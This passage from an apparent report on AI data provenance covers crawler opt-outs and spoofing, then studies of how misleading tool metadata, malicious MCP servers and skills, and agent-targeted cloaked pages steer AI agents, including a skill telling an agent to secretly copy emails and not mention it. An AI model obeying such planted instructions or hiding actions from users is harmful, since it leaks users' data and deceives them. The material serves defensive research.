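- **It covers training but not live requests.** OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training data and ChatGPT-User to open a page when somebody asks for it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, text from a site that blocked only GPTBot could still enter the training data that way.
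- **One crawler has several jobs.** Google's main crawler serves both search and AI products, according to Chowdhury, so a site cannot shut it out without leaving Google's search results. Google does offer a separate name, Google-Extended, for refusing some AI uses.

The best-known accusation of evasion concerns Perplexity, an AI search company. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had used undeclared names and switched between networks to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its declared crawler. Perplexity rejected this, saying that its assistant opens pages only to answer a user's question, which it considers different from crawling, and that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it.

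The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what robots.txt covers. If Perplexity is right that a visit on a user's behalf is like a visit by the user, the rules for crawlers may not apply to it. That would not justify hiding the visitor's identity, though, because doing so leaves site owners no way to refuse such visits. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it has an interest in the outcome. Robots.txt is weak because it depends on visitors giving their real names, as Chowdhury notes, and offers no way to check them.

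### Crawlers under false names

A crawler gives its name in a field called the user agent, where its operator can enter anything. Crawlers that give their real names are often blocked for it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes an experiment that sent requests under different names to a sample of sites ranked between 10,000th and 1,000,000th in popularity. Sites refused requests in the name of GPTBot, ClaudeBot or CCBot about 20–22% of the time, but those from an unknown crawler only 3.5% of the time. They refused a fake Googlebot 10.4% of the time, so most sites evidently did not check whether Google had sent it.

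Spoofing harms both the site and the company whose name is used. Kim and colleagues found that some apparent violations by otherwise obedient crawlers could be the work of impostors. A site owner who reads the logs would then blame the wrong company, and researchers studying compliance can make the same mistake.

Sites can compare a visitor's network address with a list that the crawler's operator publishes. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) reports how such checks worked out in one small site's logs:

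| Name given | Requests the network provider did not verify | Unverified, and from a network not associated with the company |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ClaudeBot | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Googlebot | 45.3% | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| Perplexity-User | 100% | 99.1% |

The middle column is a poor measure of impersonation. About half of the requests from Googlebot and ChatGPT-User went unverified, but nearly all of those came from the right networks, and the study concludes that they were probably duplicate log entries for genuine visits. The last column is more informative, but it depends on an accurate list of each company's networks. One site's logs can't show whether the figure for Perplexity-User reflects impostors or networks that Perplexity uses but the study did not list.

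### How signed requests would help

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why address lists are a weak basis for identity. Many crawlers run on rented cloud computers, so the address belongs to the cloud company and reveals little about the customer. Their draft standard, part of a project called Web Bot Auth, uses the same kind of signature that protects a manifest:

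1. The crawler's operator publishes a public key at a web address that it controls.
2. The crawler signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address where the site can find the public key. The signature covers at least the name of the site or the full address of the page.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

An impostor could still call itself GPTBot but could not produce a signature that matches OpenAI's published key. Because the signature covers the site's name, someone who intercepts a request cannot reuse it on a different site. They could repeat it on the same site until the signature expires, so the draft relies on short signature lifetimes to limit such reuse.

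According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at a particular address, not that the operator is honest or has permission to fetch the page. The operator can also abandon one address and start again under another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard, leaves both reputation and the purpose of a visit out of the charter in its *Web Bot Auth*.

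Signatures would not have prevented what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of, since a crawler that wants to hide can send unsigned requests and pose as an ordinary browser. For the same reason, a company could not clear itself by pointing to a missing signature. The system helps mainly if sites give signed visitors better access, so that crawlers have a reason to identify themselves. But if sites turn away everything unsigned, small archives and researchers could lose access along with the scrapers. The charter notes this danger and calls for guidance on effects on the openness of the web.

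The IETF had planned to finish the authentication standard in April 2026, but the version dated September 1 was still a working draft.

### What remains when careful publishers refuse

Refusals change a training set even if everybody acts honestly, because the sites that refuse are not a random sample. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), whose study Lawenda cites, found that among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Differences in popularity did not fully explain the gap.

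Suppose a crawler would otherwise collect 900 articles from reputable sites and 100 from misinformation sites, and the sites block it at these rates. It would get 360 of the reputable sites' articles and about 91 of the misinformation sites', so the misinformation sites' share would double from 10% to 20%. The real effect on any one developer is probably smaller, because a site that blocks one AI crawler may admit others.

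Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern for GPTBot alone. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, they examined 3,668 outlets in 2025:

| Rating of the outlet | Share that blocked GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
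| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

They then compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, an English dataset made from Common Crawl. The share of text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Hyperpartisan material grew by 28.8% on the right and 18.6% on the left, relative to its earlier share.

This is consistent with blocking having an effect, but it is far from proof. OpenAI announced GPTBot only in 2023, so more than half of the period came before the rise in AI blocking. Other changes in Common Crawl or in the news business could also have contributed. A stronger test would follow the same outlets before and after they blocked CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also did not find a general loss of quality. The share of FineWeb text that a model rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

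Text collected before publishers opted out weakens this selection effect. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages. Developers who keep using that text retain better sources but ignore the publishers' current wishes. Removing it, as Apertus 1.5's developers do, respects publishers more but probably strengthens the selection effect, which gives developers more reason to license good sources or rebalance their data.

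### Tactical refusals and false ones

Some refusals are strategic, which is not improper. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list newspapers, including The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild and Le Monde, that allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, a pattern they connect with licensing agreements. For these publishers, refusal is partly a bargaining position. The resulting loss of good journalism most affects open datasets and developers who can't afford such agreements.

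Other companies want AI systems to find them. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 technology startups. Eighteen blocked an AI training crawler, and 15 of those allowed every AI search crawler. No startup did the reverse. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures visibility in AI answers, but their results are simple counts from public files.

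Operators of propaganda sites such as the Pravda network want models to absorb their material, so they gain most by leaving robots.txt open and not refusing AI training at all. Designing a pipeline to treat permission as a sign of good faith would therefore be a serious mistake.

A refusal would be false if it came from someone with no right to restrict the content's use, such as a site that copies an openly licensed text and then forbids training on it. Lawenda's survey identifies who wrote a signal but not whether it was legally valid, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how common false refusals are. The crawler studies do not show this either, since they take the rule as given and measure whether crawlers followed it.

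People who write AI benchmarks sometimes put a marker, a unique string of characters, in their test files so that developers can find the files and keep them out of training data. If somebody copies the marker into an ordinary page, it becomes an improvised refusal, and a filter that removes every marked file will remove that page too. The marker then falsely labels the page as part of a benchmark, though the author may sincerely want to stay out of training. Lawenda did not search pages for these markers. A developer who finds one outside a known test would do better to record it separately than to count it as a leaked benchmark.

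Even less is publicly known about what happens after a crawler collects a page. Site owners can see visits in their logs, but not whether a developer later trained on the page or honoured a refusal embedded in an image file.

### Where the standards stood in late 2026

The IETF's AI Preferences group (AIPREF) is trying to replace the competing vocabularies with one. In *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, Illyes and Thomson (2026) propose a line such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, which a site could put in robots.txt or send with each page. A later change would take effect only when a crawler reads the new rules and fetches the page again, so it would not apply to copies the crawler already has.

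The group has been slow to agree. It asked for final comments in September 2025, and the response was "not one we anticipated", according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The schedule in IETF's *AI Preferences* shows that the deadline moved from August 2025 to August 2026. IETF meeting minutes (2026) show that the group had removed many of the contentious terms by March. The August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has only two categories, AI training and search, and carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. The companion draft by Illyes and Thomson was still unfinished in late November.

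Under the draft vocabulary, any refusal overrides any permission when statements about the same content conflict. This would resolve the Balakot conflict in the agency's favour, provided the developer reads the statement in the file. It also means that one mistaken or false refusal outweighs every genuine permission, unless a contract or other arrangement settles the matter. Keller and Thomson warn readers not to assume they know where a preference comes from, and add that a line in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server.

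The EU's list of accepted opt-out formats is also late. Lawenda found that it had not appeared by October 2026. The Commission held a consultation from December 2025 to January 2026 and planned to seek agreement among developers, rights holders and others. The law firm CMS says the Commission will then publish the list and update it at least every two years.

The Commission has also studied a central registry of refusals that would recognise works by their fingerprints. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, fingerprinting can identify content even after people share, rename or reformat it. A photographer could then refuse once, without relying on each newspaper's robots.txt or on metadata that a publishing system may delete. The registry would need to check who owns each work, because a false claim would also apply to every copy.

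## How can false descriptions and disguised pages mislead AI agents?

An agent usually can't inspect a tool's code or see whether a website sends people a different page, so it relies on what the tool's supplier wrote and what the site's server returned. In experiments, praise, field names and list order changed which tool an agent picked. Investigators have also found hundreds of malicious entries in public registries. Deceptive pages that only agents receive seem much rarer, at least on popular sites.

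### What an agent sees when it chooses a tool

Suppose a picture editor asks an agent to email the Balakot photograph to a printer. The agent needs a tool, a program that does one job when the agent calls it. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs called servers. For each tool, the model sees the server's name, the tool's name, a description and a list of parameters, which are the details the agent has to fill in, such as the recipient and the subject. The tool's supplier writes all of this. Once the model has picked a tool and filled in the parameters, the server runs the supplier's code, which the model has never seen.

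A supplier can use this metadata to influence an agent in quite different ways:

- Persuasive wording, such as "a world-class email tool", makes no claim that anyone could check.
- A false claim misstates what the tool does or who made it. For example, a listing may promise to send 2 GB files when the real limit is 5 MB.
- A hidden instruction tells the model to do something the user never asked for, such as sending a copy of the picture elsewhere. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

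A filter that looks for commands will miss praise, and neither a command filter nor a praise filter will notice a false file-size limit.

### Which part of a listing matters most?

Tools that do the same job often differ only in details. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined metadata for 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named "send_email", with 78 different sets of parameters. They then tested whether such details affect an agent's choice.

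They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 requests for each of five tasks, such as sending an email or checking the weather. Each request came with two, three or five tools that could all do the job and differed in only one field. The researchers varied the order of the tools and fitted the results to a standard model of choice:

P(i) = exp(β · xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · xⱼ + γⱼ)

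P(i) is the probability that the model picks the tool in position i. xᵢ is 1 if that tool has the more common version of the field, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. γᵢ measures the effect of the position itself. A coefficient of β multiplies the odds of picking a tool by e^β.

The table gives the results for three tools. Each estimate covers one model and one task, and an effect counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

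| Field | Versions compared | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | Common or less common | 19 of 29 estimates |
| Tool name | Common or less common | 6 of 29 |
| Description | Brief, or with parameters or results explained | 21 of 30, all in favour of the fuller one |
| Parameters | Common or less common | 23 of 28, of which 22 favoured the common form |

Among the clear effects, the median effect multiplied the odds by about 46 for parameters (3.82 in log-odds) and about 4 for server names (1.48).

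When AI agents chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut its share of picks to 1–10%, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35–51%. "Recipient_id" probably suggests an account number rather than an email address. The penalty disappeared when both tools explained the field in the same words.

Models seem to use a tool's parameters as evidence of whether it suits the request. When a user asked to copy in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. When only the names differed, the models usually chose by position. With two tools for placing an order, all five models picked the first in at least 92% of trials.

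A supplier can win users without deceiving anyone by choosing familiar field names. The study does not show that descriptions are harmless, because it compared only ordinary ones, without sales language or lies. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum.

### Does advertising work on agents?

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether sales language affects which tool a model calls. Each trial gave a model one request and two tool listings made from the same sentences, and the model had to call one of the tools. One listing could also contain praise or a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. Wang ran every trial with the listings in both orders and fixed the analysis in advance. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini.

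| Difference between the listings | Effect on nano's picks, in points | Effect on mini's picks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One superlative | +31 | +39 |
| One verifiable specification | +28 | +40 |
| Four kinds of praise together | +44 | +43 |
| None, except that one comes first | +72 | +72 |

The last row means that the first of two identical listings won about 86% of the time. Combined praise also worked on tool types Wang had set aside until the end, adding 35 points for nano and 31 for mini.

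Praise never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the right language or region, but it made both more likely to choose tools whose numerical limits were too low. Nano picked such tools in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it, and mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. In one case, the user had a 300 MB file, and the tools accepted files up to 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Wang separated numerical limits from the other requirements only after seeing the data, so this finding is less secure than the main one.

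In an earlier exploratory experiment, sales language made all five models tested more likely to favor a listing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded least, and it preferred the second listing to the first. Adding invented statistics and endorsements to the sales copy made almost no further difference, so suppliers may have little reason to make false claims.

Wang also explains why suppliers would all use praise even if none gained from it. For nano, combined praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23. If two tools are equally good and only one supplier uses praise, that supplier's share of traffic would rise from 50% to 23/24, or 96%. If the rival then does the same, both return to 50%. Praising is each supplier's best choice unless the drawbacks outweigh the 46-point gain in traffic, which is 92% of a fair share. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so asking suppliers to hold back is unlikely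 to work.

Wang calls the main results provisional because independent raters have not finished checking whether the praise contains factual claims. Both models are also small, and a registry normally offers more than two tools.

Wang's listings were ordinary advertising. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested malicious tools with metadata designed to attract agents. The agents called these tools in 81–95% of attempts when the attacker knew the agents' field of work, and in 23–83% when the attacker did not. The researchers had already placed the malicious tools among the agents' options, so these figures leave out the difficulty of getting a tool installed.

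### Impostors in tool and skill registries

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security found a fake version of an email tool from Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a developer had copied the code of Postmark's MCP server and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. The first 15 versions worked as promised, but the next, released on September 17, also sent the developer a copy of every email. The fake package was downloaded more than 1,500 times a week, according to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025).

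Postmark had not yet published its server on npm. After Koi's discovery, it confirmed that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package", The Stack reported. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed. Users had taken the name as evidence of who published the package, and had assumed that a tool that had behaved as expected would continue to do so.

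OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a package that used the name of the official MCP server for GitHub. As soon as a user installed it, the package sent details of their computer to its author.

Agents can also install skills, which are packages of written instructions for a task, often with small programs. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that a skill typically runs with all of the user's permissions. One email skill in their study instructed the agent to copy messages to an outside address and not to mention this in conversation.

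The largest known campaign targeted ClawHub, a marketplace for agents that run on the OpenClaw software. Koi Security (2026) examined all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. Twenty-nine had names that resembled "ClawHub". According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. They needed only a description file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

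Investigators' counts vary widely. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), which scanned three marketplaces, is the largest survey in this comparison:

| Investigator | Where | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, February 16, 2026 | ClawHub | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
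| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | Two community registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | Three marketplaces | 134,934 | 82 that hid their purpose | 0.06% |

Koi audited a young marketplace during an attack. Liu and colleagues looked elsewhere and counted a skill only if it misbehaved on an isolated test computer and two reviewers agreed that it was malicious. The 82 in the last row is a minimum because people reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills. Early estimates for ClawHub also differ. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, while *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that only 76 were confirmed by hand and that there was no time to review every flagged skill. Koi and other security companies that sell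 protection have some interest in high numbers, but the academic counts also confirm real attacks.

A few large operations account for many of the malicious skills. One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills in Liu and colleagues' study, each impersonating a different brand. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them falsely claimed that the user or agent had to install other software first. The dangerous part was often outside the skill itself, so checking only the skill's code could miss it.

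People are not good at spotting bad entries either. In a study in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), 15 of 20 participants chose at least one malicious MCP server. When warned that some servers were malicious, only one participant found all four, and eight found none.

### Pages that only agents see

Cloaking began as a way to manipulate search rankings. A site showed a search engine's crawler a page full of popular terms and showed people something else. Anyone who clicked the result could notice the difference. When an agent reads a cloaked page, the user may see only the agent's answer and have no chance to notice.

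A website can mislead AI tools by sending them a different page from the one people see. SPLX, a company that sells AI security, demonstrated this in October 2025 on sites it had built. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website for a fictional designer. People saw a normal portfolio, but AI tools received a page accusing the designer of sabotaging products. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the accusations.

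In the second demonstration, Atlas scored five fictional job candidates from their online résumés. One candidate's site sent AI tools an inflated résumé, and she came first with 88 points out of 100. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people saw, she came last with 26. The other four scores did not change, so the altered résumé was almost certainly the cause. SPLX reports only one ranking of each kind, though, and does not estimate how often the trick would work.

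In a small test reported in *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), a cloaked page got a coding agent to reveal a secret value with each of the three models tried.

These demonstrations show that cloaking can work, not that websites do it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* looked for it on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. Comparing one copy of a page with another is not enough, because headlines and advertisements change between visits. The researchers therefore fetched each page as an ordinary browser before and after fetching it under an AI agent's name, and calculated

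change = min[d(A, B₁), d(A, B₂)] − d(B₁, B₂)

A is the agent's copy, B₁ and B₂ are the browser's copies, and d measures how much two texts differ, from 0 to 1. If the browser's copies differ by 0.10 and the agent's copy differs from the nearer one by 0.12, the change is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, which is below the study's threshold of 0.05. The study used a separate measure to detect added text. The method found 97% of the changes planted in a test. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of sites, while a simple comparison wrongly flagged 7.2%.

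A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as a browser on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Most of the alterations had nothing to do with AI, since an unknown crawler also got altered pages on 2.9% of sites. Many of the altered pages were just shorter or formatted differently.

The researchers checked the suspicious passages by hand and found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text that was not sent to browsers. Three were fairly harmless, such as documentation written for coding agents. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI visitors a page with text sponsored by a bank, which neither people nor Google's search crawler received. The study links this case to a public report about TIME.

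Sites more often try to influence AI systems openly. About 17% of the domains that the study reached publish llms.txt, a file of guidance for language models. About 70 sites use it to tell models how to describe them, which of their pages to prefer or which of their products to recommend. These files are strategic metadata, but they are not cloaking because anyone can read them.

The survey is good evidence that popular sites rarely cloaked their pages in this way that week, but weaker evidence about an attacker who builds a single page for one target. The researchers compared only text, so they would have missed a changed picture. They also could not send requests from an AI company's own network, so they could check for pages reserved for verified agents only at the 326 addresses they had Anthropic's Claude open.

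### Which defences help?

| What goes wrong | Defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A name passes for the publisher's identity | The registry verifies publishers | Dishonest publishers with real identities |
| A tool changes after approval | The agent stays on the approved version, or "pins" it | Harm already present in that version |
| An outsider alters a genuine listing | The publisher signs it | A stolen signing key |
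| Praise outweighs ability | The registry lists facts in fixed fields, without sales text | False facts |
| The first listing wins by default | The registry or agent varies the order | Which tool is actually better |
| A tool does more than it admits | The agent limits the tool's access; the registry tests its behaviour | Misuse of access that the job requires |
| A site sends agents a different page | The agent's operator compares copies | Pages that change for everyone |

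**Publishers and versions.** *MCP-38* (2026) recommends tying each server's identity to a cryptographic key and warning users about unverified servers, but tests neither. In the Postmark case, a verified publisher name would have shown that the package did not come from Postmark. Pinning version 15 would have kept out the later, harmful change. A signature alone would not have helped, because the same developer published both the harmless versions and the harmful one.

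Signatures are more useful when an outsider takes over a genuine tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that some server owners had accidentally published access keys to their code, which would let a stranger rewrite their tools' descriptions. If the owner kept the signing key elsewhere, the altered description would fail the signature check. Pinning has a drawback too, because a user who stays on an old version misses security fixes.

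**Neutral rewriting.** Wang tested this by putting each tool's limits in fixed fields. These are nano's results for requests where only one of the two tools had a high enough limit:

| Listing | Picked the capable tool, no praise | Picked it when the other tool had praise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 84% | 49% |
| Fixed fields | 88% | 75% |

Fields therefore helped mainly by weakening the praise, and removing the sales text helped further. For mini, fields alone made no difference, but removing the sales text added 13 points. Wang did not test whether a registry could verify the facts in the fields. It would need to, because a supplier can enter a false limit in a field as easily as in a sentence.

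Varying the order in which tools are listed would stop one supplier from getting most of the traffic by being listed first, though it would not help an agent find the better tool. It would also make inflated ratings less useful where the registry ranks by them.

**Warning models about promoted tools has mostly failed.** When Wang told five models that some tools came from commercial partners, only Claude became noticeably less likely to pick the promoted tool, by 12 points. A visible "Sponsored" label worked better, reducing that likelihood by 26–34 points in four of the five models, but a registry can only label advertising it knows about.

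Mo and colleagues tried to defend against malicious tools by adding security rules to the agent's instructions, but this lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 points when the attacker knew the agent's field of work. Rewriting the user's request also did little, unsurprisingly, since the misleading text was in the tool's description. Prompt warnings made little difference in the cloaking study either. Including a site's llms.txt directive made models about 7 points more likely to follow it, whether or not the prompt said to treat web content as untrusted.

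Limiting an agent's permissions protects against a false description even if the agent believes it. Koi found a supposed weather skill that read the agent's stored credentials and sent them elsewhere, which it could not have done without access to those files. The fake Postmark tool is harder to restrict because an email tool needs to send email, but the agent's software could show the user every recipient before a message goes out. Liu and colleagues recommend narrower permissions but did not measure their effect.

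Comparing a skill's description with its behaviour is a promising test. Of the 157 malicious skills, 115 did something that their documentation gave no hint of. Searching for suspicious patterns in the text and code was much less precise, since it flagged 4,287 skills to find those 157. But the behaviour test ran for only 60 seconds at a time. In a sample of flagged but unconfirmed skills, 93% contained triggers that had not gone off in that time, so the test probably missed some attacks. All 157 confirmed skills have since disappeared from the registries.

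An AI company could fetch a page once as its agent and once as a browser, then flag any text that only the agent received. It can do this better than outside researchers because it can use its own verified network. However, the second visit hides who is asking, so a site that refuses AI visitors could fairly object. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of similar behaviour. Zychlinski suggests that agents disguise themselves as ordinary users all the time, which would make cloaking harder but would also leave honest sites unable to recognise or refuse them. Occasional comparisons on pages that already admit the agent seem a better compromise. If an agent works inside the user's own browser, the software could compare the agent's copy with the page on the user's screen, without a disguised visit.

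## How much weight should a pipeline give to a label that can be falsified?

A pipeline should weight a label in proportion to how much more often it appears on files it accurately describes than on files it doesn't. This ratio can be high even for a label anyone could forge, if few people do. But it can drop sharply once pipelines reward the label, so developers need to keep measuring the ratio and keep records that let them reverse a bad decision.

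### A label as evidence

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the images entering a pipeline are synthetic and that 30% of the real ones carry the label "captured by camera". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that a labelled image is real = odds that any image is real × P(label | real) / P(label | synthetic)

Suppose 90% of images are real and 10% are synthetic, so the odds that an image is real are 9 to 1 before anyone looks at its label. Seeing the label multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of real images that carry the label divided by the share of synthetic images that carry it falsely. If 30% of real images and 0.1% of synthetic images carry it, the ratio is 0.30/0.001 = 300 and the odds rise to 2,700 to 1, so about 0.04% of labelled images are synthetic. If 10% of synthetic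 images carry it, the ratio is only 3 and the odds are 27 to 1, so about 3.6% of labelled images are synthetic.

| Synthetic images with the label | Likelihood ratio | Share of labelled images that are synthetic | Share of unlabelled images that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.04% | 14% |
| 10% | 3 | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 18% | 6% |

At a false-label rate of 30% the label is worthless, and above that it counts against an image.

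A missing label, like a missing manifest, is weak evidence that an image is synthetic, because 70% of real images lack one too. At the 0.1% rate, an unlabelled image has about a 14% chance of being synthetic, only slightly above the 10% base rate. A pipeline that rejected every unlabelled image would lose 63 real images for every 10 synthetic ones. A missing label becomes strong evidence only when nearly all real images carry one. If 99% did, an unlabelled image would have about a 92% chance of being synthetic.

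Developers can multiply the ratios for several labels only if the labels fail independently. If one uploader typed the camera label, the date and the credit, and each has a ratio of 3, the product of 27 may be too high, because someone willing to falsify one label could falsify all three.

### Why false labels may become more common

Forgers have little reason to fake a label until a pipeline rewards it, so a false-label rate measured before then is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Economists have studied versions of this problem for decades.

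Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how unverifiable quality can destroy a market. In one example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only owners know their own car's quality. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. At a price p, owners offer only cars with a quality below p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price. The same happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

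Akerlof counts the honest sellers driven out of a market among the costs of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose. The comparison with image labels is inexact, because most pipelines don't pay for the pictures they collect, but photographers do need equipment and effort to add a trustworthy label. If pipelines discount the label because of fakes, some photographers will stop adding it. Suppose the share of real images with the label falls from 30% to 10%, while the share of synthetic images with it stays at 10%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1, so the label no longer helps distinguish real images from synthetic ones, even though forgery hasn't increased.

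Michael Spence's 1973 work on job-market signals explains when a label can separate honest users from dishonest ones. Employers can't see how productive an applicant is, but they can see the applicant's education. Education could work as a signal even if it taught nothing useful, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), but only if it costs productive people sufficiently less than others. Applied to a provenance label, the condition is

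cost to an honest user < value of acceptance < cost to a forger

If a label costs an honest photographer 1 cent per picture and a forger 50 cents, only honest people will use it when acceptance is worth 10 cents. If pipelines favour labelled pictures enough to make acceptance worth $1, forgery becomes profitable. Typing "captured by camera" into a text field costs everybody almost nothing, so no level of reward will attract honest people and deter forgers. A signature made inside a camera can be much harder to fake, until somebody finds a cheap way to make the camera sign the wrong picture.

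The cost of a label can also depend more on wealth than on honesty. A label may be too expensive for a witness with an old phone, while a well-funded propagandist can afford it. The Academy also describes an outcome in which nobody gets an education because employers don't treat it as a signal. Similarly, a good label may go unused because few pipelines check it.

Economists call labels cheap talk when they are free to write and nobody can check them. Such labels can still be informative if the writer and the reader want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a better-informed sender will then report only broad categories. In a standard example, an uploader knows a picture's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and wants the pipeline to rate it 0.1 too high. The uploader would exaggerate any precise score,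 but can honestly report whether the quality is below or above 0.3. The pipeline would then rate the picture at the category's average, 0.15 or 0.65. An uploader whose picture is exactly 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and every other uploader does best by choosing the true category. If uploaders wanted ratings 0.25 or more too high, they would not report even two categories honestly.

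When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, cheap talk carries no information, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. The intended reader of a label therefore matters. A caption written for blind readers, or a date a photographer entered for a private archive, deserves more weight than sales text written for AI agents.

### What verification, liability and reputation change

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. A plain-text label is close to cheap talk. A sound signature moves a label towards verifiable disclosure, since anyone can strip the signature but few people can forge it.

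A forger who weighs gains against losses will use a false label if

value of acceptance > c + d · L

where c is the cost of making the label, d is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss that follows.

Verification raises d, and random audits can do this with little work. If 3.6% of labelled images are synthetic, a random check of 100 will find at least one about 97% of the time. If the share is 0.04%, it will find one only about 4% of the time. The auditors need some way to establish the truth, such as asking photographers for their original files, and they should repeat the audit after any change that makes the label more valuable. The NSA suggests that abrupt changes in a system's inputs or outputs are more likely to indicate an attack, while gradual ones are more likely to be ordinary drift. That rule seems unreliable for labels, because forgers may respond gradually to a new reward.

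**Liability** raises L. Akerlof gave dealers' guarantees on used cars as one way markets cope with hidden defects. The NSA similarly advises organisations to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that their systems contain no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this, because a supplier who never looked could sign honestly. It would be better to require a description of the checks and their results, which the NSA also recommends where possible.

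**Reputation** also raises L if the identity behind a label is worth keeping. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that producers sign their claims about a model so that users can trust a producer less after a false claim. If an account is worth $500 and audits catch 1% of forgeries, the expected loss per forgery is $5. If the forger can open a new account for free, the loss is close to zero. A good record does not guarantee good conduct later, since the fake Postmark tool had 15 harmless versions before a malicious one.

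Akerlof warned that institutions that vouch for quality can gain too much power. If a few certificate authorities decide whose labels count, their mistakes and prices will affect every small publisher.

### When is a wrong acceptance worse than a wrong rejection?

Let p be the probability that an image is synthetic, A the cost of wrongly accepting it and R the cost of wrongly rejecting a real one. Accepting is the better choice if p · A < (1 − p) · R, or

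p < R / (A + R)

The earlier figures then lead to different decisions depending on what is at stake:

| Cost of wrong acceptance, compared with wrong rejection | Accept if p is below | Labelled, p = 0.04% | Labelled, p = 3.6% | Unlabelled, p = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 100 times as high | 1.0% | Accept | Reject | Reject |

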